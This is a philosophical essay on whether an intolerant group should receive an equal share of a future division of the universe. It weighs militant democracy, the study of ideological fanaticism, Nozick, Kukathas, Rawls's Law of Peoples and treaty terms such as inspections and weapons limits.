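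Loewenstein's *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, II* (1937) describes countries that had fought back, and Finland is his best case. In 1930 Finland outlawed parties that aimed to change the political order by force, which at the time meant the Communists. The Lapua movement, a nationalist group that had pushed for action against the Communists, then turned to terror and armed revolt. The government used the same laws against it, and the revolt collapsed in March 1932. Finland went on to ban party armies and political uniforms, but it let a fascist party take part in politics, and that party never became important.

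Loewenstein also considered the objection that no state can suppress an idea, and he largely accepted it. Liberalism outlived the European monarchies that tried to crush it after Napoleon, and German socialism survived a twelve-year ban. He thought fascism was different because it was only a technique for gaining and keeping power, which a state could defeat by outlawing each of its methods.

His answer does not cover a doctrine that people sincerely believe, such as the Order's. But refusing the Order a share is different from trying to stamp out its creed, because its members could still believe that everyone should live under their rule. They would have fewer resources to bring this about.

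Loewenstein's point about timing applies more directly to space. A government that waits until its enemies have an army risks civil war, and people who wait until the Order has a fleet risk a war across many galaxies. Some of his other points apply less well. Fascists captured parliaments, courts and police forces that they shared with everyone else, but a partition leaves few shared institutions to capture. Militant democracy also usually imposes narrower penalties than taking all of a group's resources. The postwar German constitution, for example, allows a court to ban a party, but the party's former members keep their homes and savings.

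### Three marks of fanaticism

Loewenstein feared people who wanted power for its own sake, whereas *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a 2026 study by David Althaus and co-authors, is mainly about sincere believers. It defines ideological fanaticism by three characteristics.

Fanatics are certain about both facts and morals. They believe they have found an infallible authority, such as a holy book, a leader or a party, and they regard doubt as mistaken and evil. The Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that ruled Cambodia in the 1970s, had a slogan that its organisation could not make mistakes.

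They also divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them". The enemy may include people who agree with them about almost everything. Stalin executed fellow communists who followed Trotsky, and the Islamic State murdered Muslims it considered insufficiently pious.

Finally, they are willing to use any means, including extreme violence, because they think victory will redeem the world.

The most dangerous fanatics have all three marks. A Nazi who held his views tentatively might change his mind. A person without hatred would lack a motive for mass harm, and one who hated others but would not use violence would do much less damage. Strong moral conviction alone does not make someone a fanatic. Martin Luther King Jr. held radical views for his time, but he remained open to evidence, worked with people of other races and opposed violence.

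By this definition, many intolerant people are not fanatics. Nobody has shown, for example, that the Order hates outsiders or would kill them.

Althaus and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that fanatics would keep to a peaceful division. They may treat any compromise as a betrayal, or want something no division could provide, such as the elimination of another people. Others may also find their threats easier to believe than their promises, because someone who thinks you are evil may well carry out a threat to hurt you but has less reason to keep a promise. Nazi Germany signed a non-aggression pact with the Soviet Union in 1939 and invaded it two years later. A partition relies on this kind of promise, since each group must agree to leave the others' shares alone.

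The study also offers little hope of changing fanatics' minds, because many of them reject the idea that learning more should alter what they believe. In the online discussion of the study, Althaus added that as scarcity recedes, more disagreements may be about ultimate values, and that fanatics may leave no room for change, trade or compromise. The study does cite an experiment in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories, even among strong believers. But the participants were willing to have those conversations, unlike the people Popper worried about.

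### One per cent of the universe

In one future the study considers, fanatics keep a small part of space forever. According to the study, even 1% of the accessible universe could contain astronomical suffering, and the fanatics' presence could be a permanent source of conflict. The Order's ten shares out of a thousand would be 1%, so the same risks would apply if it turned out to be fanatical.

Althaus and colleagues expect much of the suffering to come from a desire to punish. With advanced technology, fanatics could easily torment people they considered wicked, and do so without end. To see how common such wishes are, the researchers surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries and analysed the 1,084 who met their criteria. Between 11% and 25%, depending on the country, consistently supported creating a hell, meaning that they agreed with the idea and, in separate questions, chose "forever" and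 a figure of at least 1%. The researchers urge caution because the questions were abstract, the samples were not representative and many people contradicted themselves. The results are weak evidence of what anyone would do with a galaxy, but they make it harder to assume that nobody would want to create a hell.

The two parts of the warning call for different responses. Suffering inside a share harms those who live there, and sealing the share off perfectly would not help them. This is a reason to limit what every owner, whatever their creed, may do to the beings in a share, but it is not an objection to the owner being rich. Conflict endangers outsiders, and how serious that danger is depends on whether the fanatics could attack successfully.

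The study gives strong reasons to fear giving fanatics an unrestricted share, but it does not call for total exclusion. It explicitly rejects the position that fanatics "must be utterly disempowered at all cost", because such an absolute policy would itself risk conflict. It notes that influence comes in degrees, and it favours a charter that would forbid anyone to inflict extreme suffering.

### Exclusion gives people a reason to fight

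A group with a share has something to lose from war. Suppose the Order cares only about how many of the thousand shares it controls, and would end up with all of them if it won a war and none if it lost. If it already has ten, attacking increases its expected holdings only when its chance of winning is above 1%. If it has none, any chance of winning makes an attack worthwhile.

Excluding the Order would eventually weaken it, because it would have no galaxies to develop. But nobody will have developed any galaxies on the day of the division, so the Order would still have whatever weapons and allies it had the day before, along with a new grievance.

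Giving people a share does more to keep the peace if their wants are limited. Althaus and colleagues quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thinks most people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. Once such people had enough space, they would risk very little for more. Althaus and colleagues think, perhaps rightly, that fanatics are more likely to have unlimited ambitions. A group that wants the whole universe might accept its share and attack later, with far more resources. The case for exclusion is strongest for a group like this, if others can identify it in time.

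Identifying an intolerant doctrine would become harder if people knew they would lose a galaxy by admitting to it. After Czechoslovakia banned its Nazi parties in 1933, Konrad Henlein organised a new party that scrupulously obeyed the law. In the 1935 election it won the support of almost 70% of the country's Germans. Loewenstein thought the laws had at least kept Henlein's party from becoming a military organisation. But a test of doctrine would exclude the Order, which states its aims openly, and miss a group that kept quiet about the same aims.

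### Who decides who is intolerant

People have used Popper's warning against very different enemies. Mounk notes that the villains in the original cartoon were Nazis, and that a later version replaced them with preachers of intolerant forms of Islam. Other versions target anti-capitalists or Chinese communists. German writers have cited Popper in favour of banning the populist party Alternative for Germany. *On the Paradox of Tolerance*, an essay on a libertarian website, criticises the far right for treating Popper's paragraph as permission to persecute anyone it chooses, and people on the far left for using it to justify laws against hate speech.

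Mounk also points out that the people who decide whom to exclude are almost by definition powerful. Popper thought tolerance followed from the fact that everyone makes mistakes, and this includes the people who judge other people's doctrines.

Some of Loewenstein's own examples support this objection. In May 1933, the Austrian government of Engelbert Dollfuss outlawed all subversive movements. Nine months later it crushed the Socialists, whom Loewenstein considered intensely loyal to constitutional government, and set up a one-party state. In Estonia, President Konstantin Päts used emergency powers against a movement modelled on the Nazis and then ruled through a single party. Loewenstein praised this as saving democracy by undemocratic methods. He considered the suspension of constitutional government temporary, but he expected the democratic constitution that followed to be of what he called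 the "new authoritarian type".

Militant democracy also influenced the American government during the Second World War, according to an essay by Udi Greenberg summarised in e-flux Conversations' *Trump and the History of "Militant Democracy" in the US*. The government held Japanese Americans and thousands of Latin Americans in preventive detention in those years. Loewenstein wanted "liberal-minded men" to use emergency authority and remain answerable to the people, but he did not show how to keep that authority away from anyone else.

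People would be more tempted to misuse the label when galaxies were at stake. Althaus and colleagues estimate that 500 million to a billion people today, or 6–12% of humanity, could count as ideological fanatics. They stress that the figure is very uncertain and depends heavily on where one draws the line. It also relies mostly on surveys about support for violence, and many people who tell a pollster that violence is justified will never commit any. Excluding the Order would make everyone else only about 1% richer, but excluding 12% of humanity from an equal division would make the rest almost 14% richer, so the people drawing the line would gain by drawing it broadly.

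### Atrocities by liberal powers

An Indonesian doctoral student in sociology responded to the study by arguing that dangerous ideologies can also be respectable and liberal. In 1965 and 1966, anti-communist purges in Indonesia killed between 500,000 and a million people. Western powers encouraged the purges and provided intelligence, while the United States was presenting liberal democracy as a path to freedom for everyone.

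One of the study's authors agreed that the United States bore substantial responsibility, but attributed its conduct to a fanatical anti-communism in which the struggle was between good and evil and any means were justified. In this author's view, the American government violated liberal principles, and institutions such as a free press and independent courts help liberal societies recognise and correct such crimes. Another reader replied that communists also condemn Stalin's crimes by communist standards, and warned liberals against assuming that their principles protect them from error. Althaus agreed with that warning.

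The author's reply is a reasonable defence of liberal principles, but it weakens the case for excluding groups because of their doctrines. If a government with a liberal creed could support mass killing, a group's official creed is a poor guide to what it will do. Conduct is better evidence, but a conduct test would sometimes count against the governments most people would expect to enforce it. To refuse the Order its shares as fanatical, the other groups would need evidence that it hates outsiders and is ready to use violence against them, and they would have to accept the same test themselves.

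## Equal shares for every doctrine

Whoever tests doctrines for intolerance gains power over everyone's share and may misuse it. Testing nobody would avoid this danger. The Order would then receive its ten shares on the same terms as any other group, whatever it believed. The political philosophers Robert Nozick and Chandran Kukathas have defended something close to this for communities on Earth.

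### Nozick's framework for utopias

Nozick, an American libertarian, argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that the only legitimate state is a minimal one, which protects people from force, theft and fraud. In Part III, he defended the same state without relying on his theory of rights. He argued that people differ so much in temperament and values that no single community could be ideal for all of them. He asked the reader to imagine Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, the Buddha and Henry Ford living happily in the same utopia.

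He proposes a framework in which anyone may found a community and invite others to join, and members may leave if it disappoints them. He thinks that even if one kind of society were best for everybody, nobody could design it in advance, and people would be more likely to find it by trying many kinds and abandoning the bad ones.

The communities need not be liberal. Because members choose to join, they may accept censorship, rules about sex, or compulsory sharing of income, which Nozick thinks no state may impose. A small communist settlement may refuse to let residents opt out of sharing while they still live there. Nozick would even let people sell themselves into slavery.

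He distinguishes three attitudes that people with a utopian vision can take towards everyone else. *Existential* utopians want their kind of community to exist for those who like it. *Missionary* utopians hope to persuade everyone to join but would not force anyone. *Imperialistic* utopians would force everyone into a single pattern. Existential utopians can support the framework wholeheartedly, and missionaries can support it because they want willing converts. Imperialists will oppose it as long as anyone disagrees with them. The Order could be missionary or imperialistic, since nobody knows whether it would use force.

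### What Nozick forbids

Nozick writes that "almost" every vision of utopia is compatible with his framework. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains that "almost" excludes ideals based on force and domination. Some critics conclude that Nozick would outlaw imperialistic communities. In *The framework for utopia*, the philosopher Ralf Bader considers this a misreading, because Nozick forbids imperialistic behaviour but still lets people who dream of conquest form a community and govern it by their own principles.

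Bader defends this limit by separating people's wishes about their own community from their wishes about other people's. Everyone could in principle live in the kind of community they like best. But if the Order wants to rule its neighbours and they want independence, no arrangement can satisfy both. A system meant to be best for each person must therefore set aside wishes about how others live. According to Bader, Nozick needs no moral premise about rights to forbid conquest, because conquest is incompatible with giving everyone the community they prefer.

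An imperialist could reply that this leaves out what he cares about most. Bader partly agrees. Any common set of rules, including Nozick's, imposes an ideal on people who would prefer different rules. Members of the Order might like their own community better than any other and still resent the rule that keeps them from expanding it.

Somebody also has to enforce that rule. Nozick would have a central authority stop communities from invading one another, settle their disputes and protect each person's right to leave. He also wants some way to ensure that children learn about other ways of life, although he sees that their communities might object. So even he would not let a community use its share to isolate itself completely. He leaves open how to choose the authority and how to control one strong enough to do its job.

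Max Borders, in *Subversive Innovation*, speculates that most people who aren't politically apathetic are imperialistic utopians, and he expects powerful authorities to attack any framework like Nozick's. He admits that his evidence, mainly from the media, is anecdotal. It suggests that many people want to use the law against their opponents, which is much less extreme than wanting to conquer them. But if he is even partly right, the authority would have to restrain far more than a few zealots.

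### Kukathas and the archipelago

Kukathas is more reluctant than Nozick to let anyone judge how a community treats its members. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he traces liberalism to the European wars of religion, when thinkers such as John Locke and Pierre Bayle sought ways to live with deep disagreement. He says they regarded conflict as a permanent part of human life that people could only reduce. On this view, people need political institutions only so that they can coexist despite their differences. The book's publisher, Oxford University Press, presents the archipelago as a better metaphor for a free society than the body politic or the ship of state. Unlike people aboard a ship, the inhabitants of separate islands need not agree on a leader or a destination.

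Norton's (2021) book review, *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, sets out two reasons Kukathas gives for making toleration a first principle. Forcing different groups into a common culture causes conflict, which can become violent. People also suffer when they have to act against their consciences, and some would rather die.

Rawls sets the limits of toleration by appealing to justice. In Big Think's *How does toleration fit into a pluralistic society?*, Kukathas sees a problem with this approach. He describes toleration as a way to accommodate people who disagree about fundamental principles. People also disagree about justice, so enforcing one conception of it means taking a side.

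This implies that no group may take over another's share because it considers that group unjust. The Order's neighbours may be right that its laws are cruel, but they have no authority to correct them. The same rule protects the neighbours from the Order, which presumably considers their laws wicked.

Conquering people to convert them would go against both of Kukathas's reasons for toleration, since it breaks the peace and forces people to act against their consciences. A member of the Order might answer that his own conscience commands him to conquer, so stopping him causes the same anguish Kukathas wants to prevent. But those who stop him are only asking him to leave them alone, while he would make them live by his convictions. Someone would still have to stop him, and Mises Review's *The Inviolable Conscience* (2005) notes that Kukathas sympathises with some forms of anarchism but does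 not reject every role for the state.

Both philosophers argue for leaving communities alone, but neither was discussing who should receive galaxies that nobody owns. People could leave the Order alone without giving it anything, so the case for giving it ten shares needs further arguments.

### Fairness to persons

One argument for equal shares is that people have equal claims to what nobody owns, whatever they believe. Similarly, a court that divides an estate equally among the heirs doesn't consider whether they are tolerant.

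The argument supports equal shares for persons, which can be very different from equal shares for doctrines. Suppose fifty doctrines each received twenty shares, regardless of their following. The Order would get twice what its numbers justify. If it split into two sects over a point of ritual before the division, the two together would receive about 39 shares. Other groups would have the same reason to invent schisms. Dividing the shares equally among people removes this incentive.

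If the claims belong to individuals, the Order's leaders hold the ten shares only on behalf of its members. If a fifth of the members lose their faith, fairness suggests that they could leave and take two shares with them, even though the Order might call this theft. The Order would have received those shares only because each of those members had an equal claim.

### Buying peace

Equal shares would also give every group something to lose from war. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill makes a similar point about countries racing to build superintelligence. He thinks 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing.

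A stake does little good if its owner expects to lose it anyway. In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib use a well-known model of this problem, which the economists Acemoglu and Robinson developed to explain the spread of democracy. In their model, the rich fear a revolution and offer to share their wealth. The poor expect the rich to withdraw the offer once the danger has passed, so they revolt while they still can. Extending the vote makes the offer believable, because the rich can't easily take the vote back.

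The Order would have similar doubts about a share that its neighbours could cancel whenever its beliefs worried them. An unconditional share would be a more convincing offer.

However, the number of shares needed to keep a group peaceful depends on its strength, so it can differ from the group's fair share, which depends on how many members it has. Suppose the Order wants as many shares as it can get, and a war would destroy half of all the shares and leave the winner with the rest. With a 1% chance of winning, it could expect an average of five shares from fighting, so ten are enough to keep it peaceful. With a 4% chance, it could expect twenty, and ten would no longer be enough. By the same reasoning, a weak and harmless sect would get almost nothing. Dividing shares according to strength would also encourage groups to arm.

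The Order also has trouble making believable promises. Its chance of winning a war might rise as it develops its galaxies, and a deal that satisfies it now might no longer satisfy it in a thousand years.

### Insurance against being called intolerant

People who favour a test of doctrine usually imagine others failing it, but they could fail it themselves, because judges make mistakes and some are dishonest. Giving every doctrine a share without a test removes that risk.

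MacAskill gives related advice to people who want more power for those they consider responsible. He says they should doubt their ability to tell who is responsible, and often act as if they were behind a veil of ignorance, not knowing which position they would occupy. They would then want to increase the total to be shared, and would have no reason to increase one particular person's share.

Althaus and colleagues estimate that up to 12% of people could count as fanatics. If a test excluded that many, and nobody knew in advance who would fail, everyone would face a 12% chance of getting nothing. The larger shares for those who pass would offset this risk, leaving the average share unchanged. Anyone who cares more about their first galaxy than their thousandth would refuse this gamble if nothing else were at stake.

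The test could still be worthwhile if it made people safer. Someone who mainly wants to avoid ending up with nothing should accept it only if it removes more than a 12% risk of being conquered. A test that excluded just the Order would need to remove more than a 1% risk.

The insurance argument is therefore much stronger against broad tests than against narrow, accurate ones. It is also less persuasive to groups that are confident they would pass. A group with a long record of tolerance might think it has almost no chance of being excluded, although it would also have to trust the judges.

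### Doctrines that are cheap to satisfy

Some people could have nearly everything they want with a tiny fraction of the universe. For example, if a community of monks wanted one quiet planet, nobody else would notice the loss. MacAskill and Moorhouse, writing for Forethought, argue that humanity should try to give such people what they want, because we are very uncertain which moral view is correct and satisfying these views would take so few resources.

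Some members of the Order may be almost as easy to satisfy. Those who mainly want to live under its laws could do so on a few planets, so ten shares would be far more than they needed. But members who want everyone else to live under those laws would be dissatisfied even with 999 shares if one independent neighbour remained. A share might still make the Order less dangerous, because members who only wanted a place to live that way would have less reason to follow the others into a war.

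### Deciding who counts

In 2018 MacAskill imagined giving every living person an equal portion of the universe. In his 2025 essay he asks whether future generations, past generations and digital people should also receive portions, and what to do about people who don't value distant star systems at all. He asks whether owners may create beings that suffer terribly, how many star systems to leave as nature reserves, and which resources to govern collectively. He says he doesn't have good answers to these questions.

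Digital people are a problem for any division by headcount. Suppose they count equally with other people, and the Order, which has 100 million of the world's ten billion people, creates ten billion digital believers just before the division. It would then have slightly more than half of the new population and receive about 505 of the thousand shares.

Goldstein and Salib discuss a similar problem with elections. If every AI had a vote, whoever could afford the most computing power could create the most voters. They suggest limiting how fast AIs may reproduce, or capping their combined share of the vote. People dividing the universe might instead count only those alive on some earlier date, but this would leave out everyone born later. Such rules need not mention doctrine, so they are compatible with equal treatment. But someone would have to settle them before the division, when every group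 would have a stake in the outcome.

If nobody decides how to divide future resources, MacAskill expects something like "seizers keepers", where the first country or company to grab resources keeps them indefinitely. He thinks this is very unlikely to be the best method.

### The economic objection

Goldstein and Salib are less worried about people keeping what they reach first. They want markets and democratic governments to manage the far future, and they object to equal allocation because it divides ownership too finely. A buyer who needs many small holdings must bargain with every owner, and any one of them can hold out for a higher price. Common ownership gives people less reason to put a resource to good use, because they must share the proceeds. Goldstein and Salib prefer clear, individual, medium-sized holdings, even if the owners got them by arriving first.

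They expect trade to correct a bad initial distribution by moving resources to the people who value them most. Governments could also tax the rich or break up their companies. Rockefeller and Carnegie gained enormous early advantages in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today.

This objection to equal shares is weak at the scale people have proposed. A thousandth of the accessible universe is still vast, and by MacAskill's rough figures even one person's share might contain a thousand galaxies. Goldstein and Salib also expect AI to greatly reduce the cost of bargaining. They cite the Coase theorem, which implies that if bargaining cost nothing, people would reach an efficient outcome by trading, whoever owned the resources at first. If that cost falls close to zero, an equal division will waste very little, and people can choose it because it is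 fair.

"Seizers keepers" involves no test of doctrine either. If the Order built the fastest ships, it could take far more than ten shares, while groups with no desire to expand would get the least. Goldstein and Salib would rely on democratic government to correct this. They imagine a hierarchy of federated governments in which those covering more territory impose weaker requirements, and some planets largely govern themselves.

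In such a hierarchy, the Order and its distant neighbours might share only the broadest level of government, which would be the weakest. The United States could break up Standard Oil because the company was subject to American courts. A weak federation would find it much harder to break up the holdings of a group with its own fleet.

Goldstein and Salib argue that people who lose elections accept the result because they may win later, and that constitutional rights protect minorities. The Order, with 1% of the vote, might not find this reassuring. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a majority could ban things it doesn't care about but a minority values highly. The Order therefore has good reason to prefer governing its own share to voting in a larger federation.

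### Growing a share through trade

If owners can trade, equal shares might not stay equal. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. Though he controls very little of the world's wealth, he might acquire most of the coins because he wants them more than their owners do. A group that cared intensely about territory could buy galaxies in the same way, especially from people who had no use for them.

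A patient group could also grow by saving. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people who save and invest gain wealth relative to those who spend, and that people with a badly mistaken ideology can still be patient. If the Order's holdings grew 1% a year faster than everyone else's, the Order would catch up with all the other groups combined in about 460 years. If they grew only 0.1% a year faster, catching up would take about 4,600 years. Both periods are short compared with the billions of years a partition might last.

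These figures assume that other people keep selling, but many would not. Groups that want as much territory as possible have little reason to sell any, so the Order would have to buy mainly from people with modest wants. After enough trading, groups with unlimited ambitions might own almost everything. Some would be peaceful, such as utilitarians who want to fill galaxies with happy people, but others might be expansionist.

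Goldstein and Salib argue that even groups with unlimited ambitions can gain from trade. One group could specialise in propulsion and another in turning matter into computers, and by sharing the results they could reach galaxies that would otherwise move out of reach. Such trade could make the Order richer without giving it more territory, and could give it a reason to keep the peace with its suppliers.

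Nozick would not object to the Order's purchases themselves, since the sellers agree to them. But the sellers' neighbours didn't agree, and they now live next to a larger Order. Economists call such effects on outsiders externalities. Goldstein and Salib expect governments to be able to tax harmful externalities, most of which they say are local. A growing military power might be an exception, because it could endanger everyone within reach. The Order might also buy galaxies where people already lived. Unless those people kept some right to refuse its rule, it could govern them without using force.

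### Would limits on trade help?

People could prevent this growth by banning trade in territory. The Order would stay at ten shares, but everyone else would lose the benefits of trading. In the simple model from *Stratified Utopia*, a permanent ban on trade after an even split would make both sides lose almost half of what they could have had.

A cap on each group's total holdings would do less damage. If no group could own more than fifty shares, most useful trades could still go ahead, and nobody would have to judge anyone's beliefs. But the Order could grow to five times its original size, and it might evade the cap by buying through friendly sects. The cap would also restrict harmless groups that had good uses for more space.

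Banning trade would not stop the Order from growing by persuasion. If a tenth of the people in the other groups converted and brought their shares with them, the Order would gain 99 shares. Nozick's missionaries may win converts this way. A cap that counted converts' property would make some of them give it up to join a religion, while a cap that ignored it would let the Order keep growing as long as it won converts.

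## Shares with conditions attached

A cap on holdings is one condition people could attach to a share without judging anyone's doctrine. They could also forbid certain weapons, send inspectors, or require owners to let dissenters leave. An intolerant group would receive its share like anyone else but could lose some or all of it by breaking the terms. The fullest philosophical model of this middle position comes from a book about foreign policy.

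### Rawls on illiberal peoples

In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls (1999) asks how liberal countries should treat non-liberal ones. He imagines a "Society of Peoples" whose members keep treaties, stay out of one another's affairs, respect human rights and normally fight only in self-defence. Some are liberal democracies. Others are "decent" peoples, who do not treat all their members as free and equal citizens but pass two tests.

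The first test is that a decent people has no aggressive aims. It pursues its goals through diplomacy, trade and other peaceful means. It may want more influence abroad, as long as it respects other societies' independence and their religious and civil liberties.

The second test concerns domestic law, which must secure a short list of human rights for everyone. These include life and the means of subsistence; freedom from slavery, serfdom and forced occupation; personal property; and the right to have similar cases treated alike. The state may favour one religion but may not persecute the others. Judges and officials must sincerely and not unreasonably believe that the law serves a common good, and be willing to defend the law in public.

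The government must also consult the people it governs. They may be represented through groups instead of having one vote each. But they can dissent, and officials must give them a reply that addresses the objection. Rawls adds a right to emigrate, with help for those who use it.

Rawls wants liberal peoples to accept such a people as an equal member in good standing, and not just leave it alone, even though it does not treat its own members equally. He compares this to consulting the Catholic and Congregational churches as equals on a question of policy, although only the Catholic Church is a hierarchy. He also thinks contempt would cause resentment and discourage reform, whereas a people treated with respect may come to see the advantages of liberal institutions for itself.

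Rawls's example is an imaginary Muslim country called Kazanistan. Only Muslims can hold its highest offices, but people of other faiths practise their religions without fear and can rise to senior rank in the army. Its theologians interpret jihad as a spiritual and moral duty, and its rulers have not sought an empire. Dissent has already led to important reforms in women's rights. Rawls does not consider Kazanistan perfectly just, but he thinks something like it is the best we can realistically hope for.

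### From belief to conduct

Kazanistan's doctrine is intolerant because it allows only Muslims to govern. Rawls admits the country anyway, judging it by how it treats its neighbours and its own people rather than by what its leaders believe about the equality of citizens.

Beliefs still matter, because the first test covers aims. A government planning a conquest would fail before it attacked anyone. The Order, which wants everyone to live under its rule, would pass if it relied on persuasion and fail if it meant to use force, so its creed alone does not determine whether it passes.

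The second test depends more on facts that outsiders could check, such as whether the Order enslaves anyone, answers its dissidents or lets people emigrate. A group can hide an intolerant creed by keeping quiet about it, as Henlein's party did in Czechoslovakia, but hiding a slave economy from resident inspectors would be much harder.

Rawls calls a regime an *outlaw state* if it violates human rights or uses war to advance its own interests. Well-ordered peoples (liberal and decent ones) may fight an expansionist regime only when they "sincerely and reasonably believe" that it seriously endangers their safety. This is almost the same condition he set in section 35 of *A Theory of Justice* for restricting an intolerant sect at home. Short of war, well-ordered peoples can expose the regime's abuses in a common forum, refuse it economic help, and keep it out of arrangements that benefit their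 members. Rawls doubts that criticism alone would be enough.

In a footnote, he considers a developed society, resembling the Aztecs, that is harmless to its neighbours but enslaves its lower class and sacrifices some of them in its temples. He would first try to convince its rulers that they would gain from cooperation, which they cannot join until they end these practices. If the abuses were egregious and sanctions failed, he would accept intervention by force. He therefore would not let the Order do whatever it liked in its own galaxies, even if it never threatened anyone outside them.

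These milder measures work only on a society that wants something from outsiders. Rawls admits that we have no real way to influence primitive societies that live in isolation. The holders of a sealed share could be just as isolated, however advanced their technology, because they would have no trade to lose and might never hear the criticism. Their neighbours could then only use force or do nothing.

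Rawls also describes "benevolent absolutisms", which respect human rights but give their members no meaningful say in government. Rawls does not consider them well-ordered, so they lack full standing, but he says they may defend themselves against invasion. People dividing space could similarly let a group keep its galaxies if it attacked nobody and respected basic rights, even if it refused to consult its members. The other groups could still withhold the benefits of full membership.

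### Does Rawls tolerate too much?

Liberals tolerate illiberal religions at home, and Rawls extends this toleration to illiberal countries. Tan (2001) rejects the analogy in *Critical Notice*. A liberal state tolerates an illiberal church because the church accepts the state's political principles, but an illiberal country has rival political principles, which Tan thinks a consistent liberal must oppose. In an earlier paper, *Liberal toleration in Rawls's Law of Peoples*, Tan (1998) traced the problem to the idea of toleration in Rawls's political liberalism itself, rather than to a mistake in applying it abroad.

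Rawls agrees that Kazanistan treats some of its members unjustly, and he leaves liberal citizens free to say so, but he denies that this entitles outsiders to punish it. He seems right, since people often have no authority to correct an injustice they can plainly see. Tan has a stronger case against Rawls's offer of full good standing, because a country can leave its neighbour in peace without respecting it as an equal.

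Other critics point out that Rawls would judge the same practices differently depending on where the border runs. A province that subordinated women would have to obey liberal rules while it belonged to a liberal country, and could escape many of them by becoming independent. Giving the Order its own share could have the same effect on a huge scale. Women who had equal rights before the division might afterwards have only the rights on Rawls's short list.

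Some also argue that, in practice, only liberal democracies protect even the rights on the short list. Rawls allows that this may be true, and says that if history and social theory showed hierarchical regimes to be nearly always oppressive, "the case for liberal democracy is made". His main precedent for Kazanistan is the Ottoman Empire, which tolerated Jews and Christians, but this is weak evidence that rulers with a galaxy to themselves could be trusted.

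Tan's objections are compatible with giving resources to illiberal groups. Rawls argued that peoples who reject liberal justice at home would also reject liberal principles for distributing wealth between countries. Tan replies that they could easily accept equality between societies, from which many would gain, while rejecting it within their own. By the same reasoning, the Order could agree to divide space equally without giving up any of its creed. But Tan warns that wealth divided equally among societies may never reach the individuals in them. The Order's leaders could keep nearly everything its ten shares produced and still meet Rawls's subsistence requirement.

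### Does he impose too much?

Audard's *Peace or Justice?* (2006) describes the opposite complaint, which she associates with John Gray and Barry Hindess, that Rawls's rules are Western liberalism presented as a law for everyone. Audard partly agrees. Rawls wants peoples to accept his principles willingly, as citizens come to accept a just constitution, and he hopes that decent peoples will become more liberal. She objects that many cultures keep the peace by bargaining, compromising and keeping promises, which doesn't require anyone to adopt foreign principles. She thinks a demand for inner allegiance can be worse than open pressure from outside, because it challenges religious authority.

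Rawls replies that the rights on his list are not specific to liberalism. He argues that any system of cooperation needs them, because a society that regularly violates them is only giving orders by force. He does not derive them from a religion or a theory of human nature. He also opposes liberal governments offering subsidies to make other peoples more liberal, because he thinks foreign policy should not appear coercive.

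This works well for the ban on slavery but less well for the duty to consult, which a devout monarchy might regard as a foreign invention even if its subjects were content. Terms for a share could follow Audard's advice by covering only what owners do. The Order would have to keep its fleet small and its borders open, but its members could go on believing that both rules were wicked. Rawls distrusts such bargains because they depend on a balance of forces. If the Order grew strong enough to break the terms safely, its members would have no reason of their own to keep them, so someone else would have to enforce them.

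### Alexander's Archipelago

The blogger Scott Alexander gives that job to a central authority. In an essay that Slate Star Codex Abridged reprints as *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), a wizard reveals an unsettled archipelago and gives a ship to any group large enough to start a colony. The colonies can be as illiberal as they like, so one might have an absolute monarch and another might ban all sexual deviancy. Alexander would even let white separatists have their own community, partly so that black people don't have to live next to them.

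The central authority, UniGov, has an army that every community helps to pay for. UniGov crushes anyone who invades a neighbour, and it uses force against communities that refuse to stop polluting in ways that endanger others. It also lets each community decide how much contact to have with outside media. Nozick's framework for utopias has a similar protective authority, but Alexander describes the authority's duties in more detail.

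Most of that detail is about people who want to leave. Anyone can walk into a UniGov embassy and get a free ticket to another community. If a community coerces people into staying, UniGov "burns their city and salts their field". Children might not know they can leave, so UniGov regulates how communities raise them and sends a teacher to tell every child about the alternatives. The Order could block foreign broadcasts, but it would have to admit the teacher.

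Alexander doubts that a right to leave would do much on its own. Americans can move to Canada, or to any of fifty states with different laws, but very few do for political reasons. Their homes, jobs, friends and families keep them where they are. A dissenter in one of the Order's galaxies might have to leave behind everyone they had ever met, with no prospect of visiting. So if few people left, that would be poor evidence that the rest were content.

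### A charter against extreme suffering

In their study of fanaticism, Althaus and colleagues imagine an "intergalactic constitution" that would leave owners more freedom in most respects. They think its most important provision might be a universal ban on deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering on any sentient being. Unlike Rawls's list, which covers the rights of people in a society, the ban would also protect animals and any digital minds that can suffer.

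This condition would permit much that Rawls would not. A ruler could censor every book, outlaw every rival faith and consult nobody, as long as no one suffered extremely as a result. The word "involuntary" would also cause disputes. It would let ascetics choose hardship, but a community could raise children to regard torment as holy and then point to their consent. Althaus and colleagues worry elsewhere in the study that fanatical groups might inflict suffering on their own members for the sake of purity.

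In a footnote, they extend similar protection to fanatics. They reason that if the charter stops fanatics from doing what others find abhorrent, it should also stop others from doing what fanatics find abhorrent, such as gratuitously burning holy books, unless there are very strong reasons to allow it. This would give a group like the Order something in return for signing, and its neighbours would usually give up little.

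Some people find other people's freedom abhorrent. If the charter protected concerns according to how strongly people felt them, the Order could demand that its neighbours stop worshipping in their own way, and the angriest groups would gain the most control over everyone else. The exception for "very strong reasons" would have to exclude such demands. A clearer rule would protect a group's deepest concerns only where others could respect them without giving up anything important in their own lives. This rule could stop people from burning a scripture they don't believe in, since they can easily do without that, but it wouldn't make them give up their own religion.

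### What the terms would prevent, and at what cost

A ban on cruelty would not stop the Order from building a fleet. The other groups could add terms that deal with this danger more directly.

| Term | What it helps to prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on weapons | Sudden conquest | Owners who comply become easier to attack |
| Inspection | Secret arming and hidden cruelty | Owners lose privacy, and inspectors learn where their defences are weak |
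| Release in stages | A new owner turning a whole share into an army | Owners must wait, and must trust whoever holds the rest |
| Distance from other shares | Surprise attacks and quarrels between neighbours | Inspectors and people who want to leave have farther to travel |
| Forfeiture on breach | Violations by owners who have much to lose | Innocent residents suffer, and accusers may profit |

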